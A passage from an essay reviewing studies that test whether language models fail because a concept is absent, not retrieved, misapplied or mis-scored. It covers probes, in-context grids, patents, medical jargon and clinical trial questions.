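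The last row is only weak evidence that models distinguish evidence strength from truth. For this test, Tayebi Arasteh balanced the numbers of true and false claims within each grade. The "high" claims in the balanced set came from different sources than the "low" ones, and a probe could separate them almost perfectly. The grade direction may therefore have been a source direction, which we would not expect to predict truth. The grade and truth directions were also perpendicular, but so are most pairs of unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space.

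After these controls, a small signal remains. The probe did better than length and hedging could explain, and somewhat better than chance within a single source. Its scores still correlated with the true grades at 0.114 after adjusting for the words-only classifier. Tayebi Arasteh reports that this was not significant in any model, although a correlation of that size across 3,093 claims would normally be well beyond chance. Steering along the grade direction changed how certain the models sounded no more than steering along a random direction did. These results do not show that the models have a general concept of evidence strength that they fail to express.

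The study also proposes using the probe to flag weakly supported claims for review. The probe classified 70.6% of claims correctly, but 72.9% of the test claims were weak, so flagging every claim would have been more accurate.

### Maps learned from a prompt

In medicine, researchers can't be sure what a model learned in training. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, avoided this problem by inventing a structure and presenting it in the prompt. They placed 16 or 25 unrelated words, such as "city" and "wing", on an invisible grid or line. The model read a long list of these words in which each word was a neighbour of the one before.

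Earlier work had found that the activations come to reflect such a grid, and Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. As the list got longer, words close together on the grid tended to have similar activations. They then tested whether the models could use this structure in two tasks.

In the first, the model had to name a possible next word. It usually succeeded when its own reply began with the list and it only had to continue. It often failed when the list was in the user's message, though only a few formatting tokens separated the list from the reply. The activations reflected the grid equally well in both cases, so a worse representation can't explain the difference.

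In the second task, the prompt followed the list with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy on the 16-word grid was about 40%. A one-square rule barely tested the map, since naming any neighbour seen in the list would be right about a third of the time on a grid. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so they could learn the rule when given the words' positions. The activations also reflected the grid less well for words in the examples than for the same words in the list.

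Lepori and colleagues call the representations "largely inert". The results fit a failure of retrieval, in which information that was present at earlier tokens doesn't reach the tokens where the model needs it. But there may never have been a map to retrieve. Suppose that four words on a line start with perpendicular vectors of length 1, and that attention adds half of the previous word's vector to each word in the list. On average, their activations are then:

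- first word: (1, 0.5, 0, 0)
- second word: (0.25, 1, 0.25, 0)
- third word: (0, 0.25, 1, 0.25)
- fourth word: (0, 0, 0.5, 1)

The first word's distances to the others increase with the number of steps along the line (0.94, 1.46 and 1.58). But the activations contain only a trace of which word came before. A model could use this trace to name a neighbour, but it would have to combine several traces to work out what lies two squares below. An intervention that moved a word to another square and changed the model's answers accordingly would be better evidence of a map.

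The researchers also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models (since replaced by newer ones), which reason in writing before they answer. They did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the researchers gave the coordinates to the two Gemini models they examined further, both solved the task almost perfectly, so they too could learn the rule. Asked to describe the structure behind a list, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. Writing out the reasoning may therefore give models another way to use such information, but an unreliable one.

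### Missing and unused knowledge about patents

Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*, used the same kind of reminder as the study of the mouldy crisps, but on pairs of very similar American patents. In one pair, both patents describe wireless devices that report back only when they fail to decode a broadcast. One specifies how often the broadcast is repeated, and the other sets aside a shared channel for the reports. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that such pairs were the same patent about 70% of the time when it was given no reminder.

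The researchers then had the model write background questions about each patent. They compared its performance when they added the questions alone to the prompt, the model's own answers, or answers based on scientific papers. The questions alone helped a little, the model's own answers helped much more, and the answers based on papers gave a smaller further gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that most errors come from knowledge the model has but doesn't use.

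This comparison is a good way to separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge, but it has a serious weakness. The two patents are always different, so anything that makes the model say "no" more often looks like better understanding. The researchers found large biases of this kind in their own check, which asked whether two patents were the same and then whether they were different. Mistral 7B tended to say yes to both questions, and Qwen 2.5 7B tended to say no to both. The added answers could also make two patents look less alike whatever the answers said, because each patent came with different text.

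Adding the background questions and answers to pairs where "different" is the wrong answer would show whether they improve the model's judgment or only make it more inclined to say "different". The researchers made some such pairs by having another model rephrase a patent. In a separate test, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped Llama recognise these rephrased patents but hardly helped it tell different patents apart.

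### Medical jargon and a misplaced emphasis

A model can also retrieve relevant information and give it the wrong weight. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared the general version of Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version trained further on medical text. The medical version was slightly worse at choosing a term's definition from five options (74.1% against 76.1%) and clearly worse at deciding whether a word in a patient's record was jargon (53.1% against 58.8%, where guessing would score 50%). In 368 cases only the medical version was wrong, and in 367 of those it had called an ordinary word jargon.

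To find out why, the researchers split each answer's score into contributions from the attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons:

score = Σ wⱼcⱼ.

Here cⱼ is one component's direct contribution to the score, and wⱼ is its weight, normally 1. The components that did best at choosing definitions were much the same in both versions. Removing the best 20 reduced accuracy on that task to chance, while removing random components did much less damage. So the medical training had apparently not moved the knowledge to other components, though this method can't detect changes in how components affect one another.

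Keng and Sun then adjusted only the weights, using examples of the jargon task, which raised the medical version's accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%. One of the attention heads best at choosing definitions had also been pushing words such as "addiction" and "tablet" towards "jargon", and the adjustment reduced its weight to about zero. The same procedure lowered the general version's accuracy by one point. These results are fairly direct evidence that relevant information in the medical version reached the output but was misapplied in this task. However, the effect is small, and most errors remained.

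The study also found some evidence of an abstract concept of technical language. Two attention heads in the general version identified materials-science terms with 77% and 74% accuracy, about as well as the whole model, but did little better than guessing on ordinary yes-or-no questions. But they reached only 56% and 55% on medical terms, and the researchers chose them from about a thousand components because of these scores. To show that they represent technical language in general, the heads would need to succeed on new examples from a third field.

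### Knowing the facts of a clinical trial

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, report an even wider gap, though they tested only the models' answers. They gave six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, short medical descriptions, each followed by a claim, and asked whether the description implied the claim, contradicted it or left it open. In one example, a patient with severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of the diabetes drug metformin twice a day, and the claim is that the treatment should improve blood sugar and protect the kidneys. A companion question tests whether the model knows that this dose is unsafe for such a patient.

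The models answered 91.8% of the companion questions correctly but only 25% of the main ones, below the 33% expected from guessing. On questions that required combining details such as drug, dose and diagnosis, they scored 4%. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but lack the structured representations needed to apply it.

A companion question includes the fact and the model only has to confirm it, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model would have recalled the fact without help.

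The other reason is that some of the answers marked correct look wrong. In one type of question, patients improve after taking a drug, but the trial has no comparison group, and the claim is that the drug works. The answer marked correct is "contradicted", but the study defines that as meaning the description and the claim can't both be true. A drug may well work even if a trial failed to prove it, so the better answer is "left open". A model that understood why comparison groups matter would therefore be marked wrong. The metformin question has a similar problem, because an unsafe dose can still lower blood sugar.

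Repeated attempts at a question gave the same answer 87% of the time, which Jullien and colleagues take as a sign that the models rely on systematic shortcuts. A consistent and reasonable understanding of "contradicted" would produce the same pattern. Counting the wrong answers of each kind would help distinguish these explanations. The models misapplied the principle if they answered that a trial without a comparison group implied that the drug worked, but they may have applied it correctly if they answered that the trial did not settle whether it worked.

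### Four causes of failure

These studies show at least four ways a model that seems to have a concept can get a low score. The model may lack the concept, because the probe detected a surface cue or the model only recognised a fact that someone else stated. The activations may encode the concept, but the model may not retrieve it where it forms the answer. The model may retrieve the concept but misapply it. Finally, the model may answer well but be marked incorrectly. Each problem has a different remedy, and steering towards the concept can at best help with retrieval and application.

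| Cause | Probe with controls for cues | Effect of a reminder in the model's own words | Most informative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | Does no better than a classifier that sees only the text | Little, since the model has nothing useful to add | Compare the model's own explanation with one from an expert, which should help more |
| Encoded but not retrieved | Succeeds at earlier tokens but fails where the model forms its answer | Answers improve | Copy the state to the later tokens and see whether the answer changes |
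| Retrieved but misapplied | Succeeds where the model forms its answer | Little, since the information is already there | Change the state or its weight and see whether the answer follows |
| Answer mis-scored | May succeed or fail | No clear prediction | Have experts mark the answers without seeing the original score |

Checking the scoring should come first, because it takes little work and scoring errors distort every other comparison. In the triage study, these errors affected both the size of the gap and the direction used for steering. The absence of a concept is the hardest cause to establish, because a probe can fail to detect a concept that is present, and an expert's explanation may help the model by revealing the answer.

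The causes can also occur together. In the patent study, a model might lack some facts, fail to recall others and also be biased towards "same". The tests therefore work better on individual cases than on average scores.

Further tests could start with the 39 hazards that Qwen still missed under the better scoring. Doctors could read those replies and remove any that were acceptable. For the rest, researchers could ask Qwen to list the risks in each message before recommending an action. If it failed to list the hazard but acted correctly once a doctor had explained it, the knowledge was probably missing. If it listed the hazard and then acted correctly, the original error was probably a failure of retrieval. If it listed the hazard and still recommended no action, it had the information but misapplied it. Asking the same questions about harmless messages would show whether the extra step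 had just made the model more likely to raise false alarms.
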